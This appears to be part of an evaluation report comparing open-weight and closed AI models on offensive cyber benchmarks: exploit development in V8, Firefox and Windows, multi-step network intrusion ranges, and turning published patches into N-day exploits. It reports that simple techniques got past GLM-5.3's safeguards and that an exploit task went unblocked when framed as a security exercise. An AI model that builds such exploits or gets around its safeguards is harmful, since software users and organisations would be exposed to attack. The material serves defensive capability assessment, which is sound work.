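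A percentage score may not show how many tiers a model completed. A model that passed the nine checks in the lowest three tiers on all 41 bugs but never escaped the sandbox would pass 369 of 656 checks, or 56%. A model that passed all 16 checks on 20 bugs and only three on each of the other 21 would score 58%, but it would also have 20 working exploits.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it did not reach code execution on any of the 41 bugs. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 had improved on the lower tiers without producing a complete exploit.

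GLM-5.3's score alone does not prove that it went further, since 54% is below the 56% that a model could earn inside the sandbox. It probably did, though. Even Mythos Preview, in its standard runs, built engine primitives on only 35 bugs and triggered only two more. A model with the same reach that never got out of the sandbox could pass at most

(35 × 9) + (2 × 5) + (4 × 2) = 333 checks

or 51%. To reach 54% without an escape, GLM-5.3 would have had to beat Mythos Preview on the lower tiers.

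GLM-5.3's 54.4% and Mythos Preview's 57.2% also come from different testers. CAISI rewrote the benchmark to run on its own software, with the reminders switched on, while Z.ai ran its own tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint test two weeks later, so one model's score can shift by 2.6 points between official tests. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is about the same, at 2.8 points, so these scores don't show which model is better.

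If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the lag at that level was about 143 days (4.7 months), from 7 April, when Anthropic announced its model, to about 28 August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights. Cheng and colleagues had predicted on 22 May that models of this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and the GLM-5.3 weights were due a little over three months after that prediction.

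The lag is longer behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below it on ExploitBench in August and was still the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in late October, more than four months after the announcement. The lag behind the same Anthropic generation was shorter for reproducing known bugs, which CyberGym tests. GLM-5.3 matched that generation's reported CyberGym score after about eleven weeks.

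According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all of the improvement to further training, largely reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever succeeds. Axios reports that the training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer that already has a capable base model may therefore be able to shorten the lag in exploit development within months.

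ExploitBench would itself make good training material, because its code is public, its grader's results are clear and repeatable, and Lee and Brumley do not hold back any of the 41 bugs for testing. There is no evidence that Z.ai trained on those bugs, but the possibility makes tests on other targets more valuable.

### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic found in its 29 September analysis that GLM-5.3 was nearly equal to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026).

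GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable Chrome exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's list prices. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost about ten times as much on average, although the typical cost on one of the easier bugs was only $43. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show which model is the better value. One success is also little evidence of how often GLM-5.3 Flash would succeed on other bugs.

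Anthropic is a competitor, so independent confirmation is useful. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's description of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, followed on 30 October with a technical note and a detailed report on GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code. It found the model more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The scores from CAISI and Z.ai imply a similar increase on ExploitBench, by a factor of about 2.5. The Japanese result makes it less likely that Z.ai's figure came mainly from favourable test settings, but it compares GLM-5.3 only with its predecessor,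 so it doesn't show how far the model trails the closed ones.

On the same day, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for another browser, Firefox, from published fixes. In July, the best open-weight model could not complete any exploits on ExploitBench. By the end of October, teams at Anthropic and Epoch AI had each seen its successor complete exploits against major browsers.

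### ExploitGym's 898 bugs

While ExploitBench covers one program in depth, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of software. Of its 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg, 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

ExploitGym gives the model a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default withholds the patch. ExploitBench provides the patch but no triggering input. To succeed in ExploitGym, the model must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve hidden text called a flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the model used some other, easier bug.

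For the main comparison, the researchers switched off the optional defences, such as memory randomisation and V8's sandbox, and gave each model two hours per bug.

| Model | Type | Total | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
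| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17% of the bugs, and the only open-weight model tested solved fewer than 1%. GPT-5.5, another closed model, solved nearly twice as many kernel bugs as Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it stopped early. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each bug, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

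Cheng and colleagues report that when successes through other bugs also count, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 36 instead of 15. These larger totals are better for measuring whether a model could break into the program at all, since an attacker would not care which bug provided the access. The smaller totals are better for measuring whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

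None of these totals measures the success rate against fully defended software. Wang and colleagues found that turning on standard defences substantially reduced the number of successful exploits, though some still worked.

Mythos Preview reached code execution on 44% of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench's standard runs, with the sandbox on, but solved 21% of ExploitGym's V8 bugs with it off. The sandbox makes exploitation harder, so it can't explain the higher ExploitBench score. ExploitBench gave the model the patch and counted the best of three runs, while ExploitGym counted a single attempt with a time limit. ExploitBench also draws on a public collection of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's bugs come from automated crash reports and some may be very hard for anyone to exploit. Because of these differences, percentages from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

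### Time limits and harnesses in ExploitGym

In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had solved 130 ExploitGym tasks with a limit of six hours per task. Mythos Preview solved 157 with a two-hour limit. With six hours, the newer Anthropic model solved 247, nearly twice GLM-5.3's total, according to eWeek's account of Z.ai's figures.

Extra time would probably have helped Mythos Preview too. Its successful runs took 55 minutes on average, while its runs overall took 102. Since 157 of the 898 runs succeeded, the average failed run must have lasted

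(898 × 102.1 − 157 × 54.7) / 741 = 112 minutes

which is almost the full two hours. Most failures therefore ended because time ran out. With six hours, Mythos Preview would probably have passed 157, and its lead over GLM-5.3 would have been larger than 27 tasks.

A time limit also penalises models that run slowly. The average number of requests per task in ExploitGym differed by a factor of eight between the slowest and fastest models, partly because some models stopped early. To avoid this penalty, Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than hours. GLM-5.1 used 118 of its 120 minutes on average, so some of its failures may be due to the speed of the service it ran on. An attacker can get around this by renting more hardware or waiting longer.

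A better harness can also make up some of the difference. With a specialised harness called DoGNAVY-Exploit, GLM-5.3 reached 157 successes, the same total as Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that the two models are equally skilled, because Mythos Preview ran in Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool and might have gained as much from a specialised harness. GLM-5.3's result with the harness is still the more relevant one for estimating what attackers can do.

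OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% (157 of 898) for Mythos Preview, so closed models appear to have improved a great deal since April. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two scores may not be comparable. No whole number of successes out of 898 rounds to 48.5%, so GPT-6 Cyber's score must be an average over several runs or come from a different set of bugs. If that set was smaller, it might also have been easier. Even with a specialised harness, GLM-5.3's best total of 157 would give it less than half of GPT-6 Cyber's rate on the full benchmark.

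## Chaining steps in a network intrusion

An attacker whose exploit works on the company's file server controls one machine, probably with only the permissions of the file service. The customer records are in a database elsewhere, and the file server may have no direct connection to it. Getting there involves three kinds of work, which attackers usually repeat several times:

- **Learning the network.** The attacker finds out which other machines exist, what they run and which of them the file server can contact.
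- **Gaining credentials and privileges.** Passwords and access keys are often left in settings files and scripts. An attacker with an ordinary account also looks for a way to become an administrator.
- **Moving between machines.** A stolen password may open a second server, which may connect to a part of the network that the first could not reach.

Little of a network intrusion depends on memory bugs, so the hard parts are choosing what to try next, remembering what earlier steps revealed, and noticing when something has gone wrong. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they must put tasks in order or fix their own errors.

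*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which only 43 were part of an attack path. On one path, an attacker had to take over the company's internal wiki, find credentials there, use them to read source code on another machine, and find a flaw in that code. The models took over the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, a system designed for penetration testing, also failed. Models also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

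### How small failure rates compound

Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is

0.95^32 = 19%

A failed step doesn't necessarily end the attack, because the model may detect the failure and try another approach. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps under three assumptions about recovery.

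| Success rate per step | No recovery | Recovers from half of its failures | One second try, as likely to work as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 99.7% |

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and always gets a second try does as well as one that succeeds 99% of the time and can't recover. The last column is optimistic, though, because a model that has misunderstood the network will probably repeat the mistake, and some errors, such as locking an account, also spoil later steps.

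In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks fail partway through. They built 1,148 small networks, each with three vulnerable machines. A model could reach the second machine only through the first, and the third only through the second. In the main test, they told the models which publicly known flaw each machine had, but not how to exploit it. Each model had one attempt per network, limited to one hour and 300 turns.

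| Model | Type | Took the first machine | Took all three | Share of first-machine successes that went on to take all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Once Kimi K3 controlled the first machine, it succeeded at each of the next two moves about 87% of the time. GLM-5.2 averaged about 81% on those moves. If those rates held for ten more moves, the gap would compound, and Kimi K3 would complete all ten 25% of the time, about twice as often as GLM-5.2 at 12%.

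These results don't show that open-weight models are ahead at intrusion. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model tested, often stopped early, with a median of 86 tool calls compared with 138 to 152 for the others. Refusals also counted as failures. Jiang and colleagues used V4-Pro to build the networks and kept only those in which it could complete the attack with help. This might have favoured V4-Pro, although it still ranked third.

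Kimi K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 15.4% when it received only an entry address and an objective, without the list of flaws. Adding a map of the network raised the rate only to 20.1%, so working out which weakness to use on each machine was a much bigger obstacle than not knowing the layout.

### AISI's range, "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The aim is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes a harness that condenses the record of earlier work so that a model can continue a very long attempt.

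TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the simulated intrusion begins with reconnaissance and an attack on a website, then moves to stealing credentials and spreading between machines. Later steps include analysing compiled programs and compromising the system that builds the company's software. These take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes half the steps has done less than half the work.

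In its July study, AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as Claude Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber work. V4-Pro therefore trailed by at least seven months on this range, compared with five on AISI's short tasks.

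AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results, partly because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked a cyber skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. The steps are largely sequential, so one missing skill can hide a model's ability to do later steps. GLM-5.2 might have completed many of the steps after the eleventh if someone had got it past the obstacle.

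If a model stalls because it loses track of the attack, a better harness or a person with modest skills might be able to keep it on track, but a missing technical skill is harder to supply. The attacker could also switch models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target.

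An attacker could also repeat the attack with a cheaper model. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but more attempts won't get V4-Pro past a step it always fails.

### The first complete attack by an open-weight model

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. According to Axios, the first model to do so was Mythos Preview, in April.

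| Model | Type | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Closed | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | Closed | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 |

By August, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

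Open-weight models took 111 days (3.6 months) to match closed models in completing at least one attack in ten attempts, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the publication of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. This lag is shorter than GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months at a much lower level, because Kimi K3 reached the minimum of one complete attack fairly soon after the closed models' jump in April.

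Ten attempts are too few to distinguish Kimi K3 from the first version of Mythos Preview. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete the range at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. The gap to the best closed models is much clearer, because a model with a 60% success rate would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, the compounding formula implies that a model would need a success rate of about 93% per step, after any recovery, to complete one attempt in ten, and about 99% to complete seven in ten. At 93%, it would complete an average of 12 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 while completing only one attempt in ten, so its failures must have been more concentrated in the later steps. This fits TechInformed's description of those steps as harder.

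### Irregular's multi-stage scenarios

The clearest results for GLM-5.3 come from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which has 13 scenarios that draw on real incidents. A model has to choose a path, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once each and refused none. In those three, it used control of one application to reach internal services, found alternative routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model.

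GLM-5.2 had completed none of the long scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit but could not complete the remaining steps. Irregular found its technical depth on short tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which did better on the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustained execution rather than a lack of sophisticated techniques. This supports one of AISI's two explanations for the stall at step 11, although AISI and Irregular used different networks.

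Irregular says GLM-5.3 followed a progression that it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August 2026, so the lag was eight to nine months if the progression began with GPT-5.2 completing a scenario. Pogorelec gives no counts for the closed models, so GPT-5.2 might have completed fewer scenarios than GLM-5.3's three, and the lag at GLM-5.3's level could be shorter.

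Closed models did not improve steadily on this benchmark either. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model than GPT-5.2, completed no scenario from start to finish. Yet it had been among the strongest models of its time on AISI's short tasks. Matching even one of the best closed models on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model can carry out long attacks.

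Counting any scenario that a model completed at least once is also a poor measure of reliability, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 used memorised code came from separate bug-finding tests and doesn't directly affect these results.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

The American consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) publishes the Cyber Weapon Index, which averages two scores out of 100, one for how well a model finds flaws in compiled software and one for how far it gets through a network intrusion. In the intrusion test, the model attacks a network that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The final goal is to become a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and machines across the network. Booz Allen tests each model with and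 without a stolen employee login, and scores it using network traffic and security logs rather than the model's own report of what it did.

The first edition, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covered 18 models. Six of them also appear elsewhere in the evidence on open-weight lags:

| Model | Type | Intrusion score | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Closed | 86 | Control of the network |
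| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 53 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 50 | Obtaining credentials |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 47 | Control of the network |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 38 | Moving between machines |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | 34 | Moving between machines |

Booz Allen wrote that only Claude Mythos could carry out the full attack, but its own table lists four models that took control of the network. Sanabria (2026) offers a likely explanation in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*: a model has to succeed reliably to get full marks. GLM-5.2 succeeded only occasionally.

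Booz Allen soon issued an addendum covering newer models, which it says replaces the original rankings where noted. As Sanabria reads the addendum's charts, GPT-6 Astra had joined Claude Mythos in completing the intrusion reliably, while three other models, including GLM-5.2, did so only sometimes.

A further update on 28 October expanded the index to 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall and took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without the stolen login. GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of GLM-5.3, ranked seventh, with an intrusion score of 70. The best previous score for a Chinese model was 47, and the best US score was 86, so the gap shrank from 39 points to 16. If Booz Allen kept the same scoring, 70 would have beaten every model in the first edition except Claude Mythos. The index doesn't express the gap as a time lag, because Booz Allen began publishing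 it only in September and did not test older closed models to see when one first reached 70.

The ranking of open-weight models also depends on the test. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on AISI's range and in the three-machine networks, but scored nine points lower on Booz Allen's index. One reason may be that the index focuses on Windows accounts and permissions, while AISI's range covers a wider mix of skills.

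Each model worked without a harness, which makes the comparison simple but unlike a real attack. Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Claude Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th of 18. Booz Allen did not test open-weight models with an optimised harness, but it thinks it likely that some combination of the two could already complete the attack, and it expects most models to be able to do so within six months. The Sonnet result makes these predictions more plausible for attackers who build good tools, though Sonnet is a closed model.

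Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks in the October tests, where Booz Allen lacked the special access that might have prevented the refusals. Their scores may therefore understate what they could do for an authorised defender.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat it measures. The Next Web reports that the company published the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The accompanying claim that coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% supports the case for buying that product. The company therefore has a reason to emphasise how dangerous the models are, but no obvious reason to favour either open-weight or closed models.

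### What ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Their designers also built an attack path into "The Last Ones", whereas an attacker in a real network can't be sure that one exists. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion about Kimi K3 to attacks on small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks in which someone directs the model and gives it initial access. Booz Allen calls its network defended, but the published method doesn't make clear whether anyone was actively fighting back, and Sanabria assumes that nobody was.

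A real operation can also take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, compared with about 20 hours for AISI's range. Over that time, machines restart, and an attacker may lose access gained only days earlier.

Liu and colleagues included some of these difficulties in their test networks. Some networks had antivirus software, decoy services that reveal an intruder, or machines that restarted regularly. In others, an AI agent acted as a defender and reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. When antivirus software removed their attack tools, models sometimes got past it by changing the tools. But they repeatedly triggered the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them in a real network.

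Across all eight networks, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15.0%. Among the open-weight models, V4-Pro completed 12.2%, GLM-5.1 11.4% and Kimi K2.6 5.7%. All three were far behind GPT-5.5, but V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 were close to Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 score excludes 12 attempts that ended in refusals. These averages combine networks with different defences, so they don't show how much the defences hurt each model.

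Larger networks show why missing defenders matter. Jiang and colleagues increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50, which lowered success rates by only about 10 percentage points. Kimi K3's median number of tool calls, however, rose from 104 to 177. In a range without defenders, the extra activity costs only time and money. Suppose instead that each call had a 0.5% chance of leading a defender to shut the attacker out. The chance of remaining in the network would be

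0.995^104 = 59%

in the smaller network and

0.995^177 = 41%

in the larger one.

Ranges without defenders probably understate somewhat how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because models that make more mistakes can retry without being caught. A range that the best closed models usually complete also can't measure how much further they could go. Sperisen and colleagues expect ranges with passive targets to stop distinguishing between strong models soon, but warn that tests with active defenders cost more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

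Other features of the tests favour closed models. For example, AISI didn't adjust its tests for each model, and closed models ran without their external safeguards in the joint test. None of the comparisons includes how often each model would have been detected, so they can't show whether the lag would be longer or shorter against a company monitoring its network.

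## Attacks that start from known flaws and published fixes

Attackers don't always have to find a bug themselves. When maintainers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new to see which lines changed, a technique called patch diffing. In the company file server example, the fix might be one new line that rejects any user name longer than 64 bytes. An attacker who reads that line learns which function was wrong, what the mistake was and roughly what kind of message would trigger it.

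A published fix also saves the attacker much of the triage, because a maintainer has already decided that the problem was real and the vendor often publishes a severity rating. The attacker still has to write an exploit and find machines that lack the fix.

### The patch gap

A flaw is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers don't know about it. After disclosure it becomes an N-day, which remains useful to attackers while some machines are unpatched. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users. In open-source projects such as the Firefox browser, the gap begins when developers add the fix to the public code, which happens before they ship the new version. Until that version ships, even users who install every update immediately are vulnerable. After the release, the gap lasts until each user updates.

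According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla, which develops Firefox, tries to make its security fixes hard to spot by describing them in the public code as ordinary improvements and leaving out details of the flaw. This protects users only if identifying the security fixes takes more effort than most attackers will spend.

Until recently, the effort was considerable. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Of the 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Most organisations could use that time to install the update.

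Defenders with early access to a strong model produce more fixes, and each published fix reveals a flaw that attackers could exploit until the fix reaches users' machines. Ament and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The number of revealed but unrepaired flaws is roughly the rate of new fixes multiplied by the length of this gap. At 100 fixes a week and a gap of 19 days, attackers would have about 270 flaws to choose from at any time. If defenders found bugs ten times as fast, the gap would have to shrink to about two days to keep that number from rising.

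Attackers with a similar model could find the same bugs, so leaving them alone would not be safer for long. But organisations have to install the fixes quickly to benefit. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, The Record reports. Hurrying also carries risks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages in the United States that appear to stem partly from the widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

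### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the company's models could turn fixes into exploits. They chose 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, from versions released in February and March 2026. For each one, the model received the code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the bug, which might have shown how to trigger it. The model had no internet access.

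The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the new one. The second was to turn the crash into code execution, which the model had to prove by reading a secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach. Each model had three trials per bug on each task, limited to three million tokens per trial.

The researchers then repeated the exercise on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. All 21 flaws allow someone with an ordinary account to gain more control over the machine, and a full exploit chain had to reach SYSTEM, the account with complete control.

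| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: code execution | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full control | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The publicly available Opus 4.8 came fairly close to Mythos Preview at reproducing bugs but was far behind at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, and Anthropic's other public models produced none. On Windows, Opus 4.8 sometimes gained read and write access to kernel memory and worked out where the kernel was, but it never combined these into a complete attack.

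Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In 50 trials on each Firefox bug, it crashed the program every time for seven bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The speed of the exploits matters more for the patch gap. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits took about 12 hours. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to move these fixes from public code to a release. On Windows, the eight chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast updating. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

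Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and took full control with one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". The crashes alone don't prove the ratings wrong, but the takeover suggests that companies take a risk when they postpone patches for low-rated flaws, because the ratings reflect what human researchers could do.

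Several features of the study made the work easier than a real attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes in advance, whereas an attacker would have to recognise them among ordinary changes. The Windows exploits would help only an attacker who already had an account on the machine.

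Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker now needs only a few thousand dollars and access to the model. In June, though, Anthropic was still limiting that access to selected organisations, and it had switched off the public models' safeguards for these tests. Criminals could not count on having access or on the safeguards being off.

### Epoch AI's attack on six Firefox releases

The release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August removed the access restriction. In October, Epoch AI tested whether the model could attack fully updated copies of Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The targets were versions 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1, each current at some point between 17 September and 26 October.

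For each version, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. It told the model to look for fixes that the stable version lacked, then gave no further help. The model had to recognise which fixes were for security and decide which flaws to combine. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. A real attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

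GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12. At API prices, a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version.

That figure leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. It spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or at least $17,000 per version, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, who would probably struggle to afford this preparation or know how to do it. Some of it was necessary only because Epoch AI was doing careful research, and an attacker would not have to repeat it for every release. If somebody shared a working set-up, the next user might pay little more than the $1,000.

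Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work. Epoch AI had described the task as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Epoch AI's experience is consistent with Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3, a competitor's model.

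#### The unpublished flaw

Published fixes alone were not enough to attack the latest versions of Firefox. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a fix for a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The attacks on the latest versions all needed a second flaw to get past these protections, which Mozilla had not published or fixed. Cornelißen reports that the model found this second flaw again, unaided, in every attempt.

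GLM-5.3 was therefore doing discovery as well as exploit development. The published fix revealed one flaw, but the model had to find another in a browser that professionals and automated tools had searched for years, and work out that it would provide what the first lacked. Tests that give a model a single bug do not measure this ability.

The six successes are also less impressive than six unrelated ones because they repeatedly used one flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. How often GLM-5.3 would succeed against Firefox now depends on whether it can find another flaw to use instead.

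#### The failure on Chrome

Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. The same amount would have paid for about 100 successful attacks on Firefox. The difference suggests that GLM-5.3 can't yet attack every well-defended program successfully, even with fixes to study.

Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded. The lighter GLM-5.3 Flash had already built a reliable Chrome exploit in another test, so this family of models can exploit at least some Chrome bugs. The experiment also predated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and Moonshot AI's early benchmark results suggested that this model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

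#### Faster releases

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes appear in the public code at random times during the week and go out in the next release, an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit would have it ready before the release for 71% of them. An attacker who needs 12 hours would have it ready for 93%. These are upper limits, since the model could not exploit every fix and the attacker would still have to get victims to open a malicious page. Weekly releases mostly reduce how long a finished exploit is useful.

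Epoch AI recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors normally review changes in public. According to Cornelißen, someone scanned a proposed security fix for the programming language OCaml in August within ten minutes after it appeared.

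Browsers are among the easier products to protect because they update themselves. Updates to router firmware and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to reach users. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have fixed maintenance windows or depend on a supplier for each update. An attacker with a slow or old model has plenty of time to attack these systems.

### The open-weight lag on published fixes

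The two studies are the best available evidence on how far open-weight models trail at this task, but they set different tests.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine | The whole Firefox browser |
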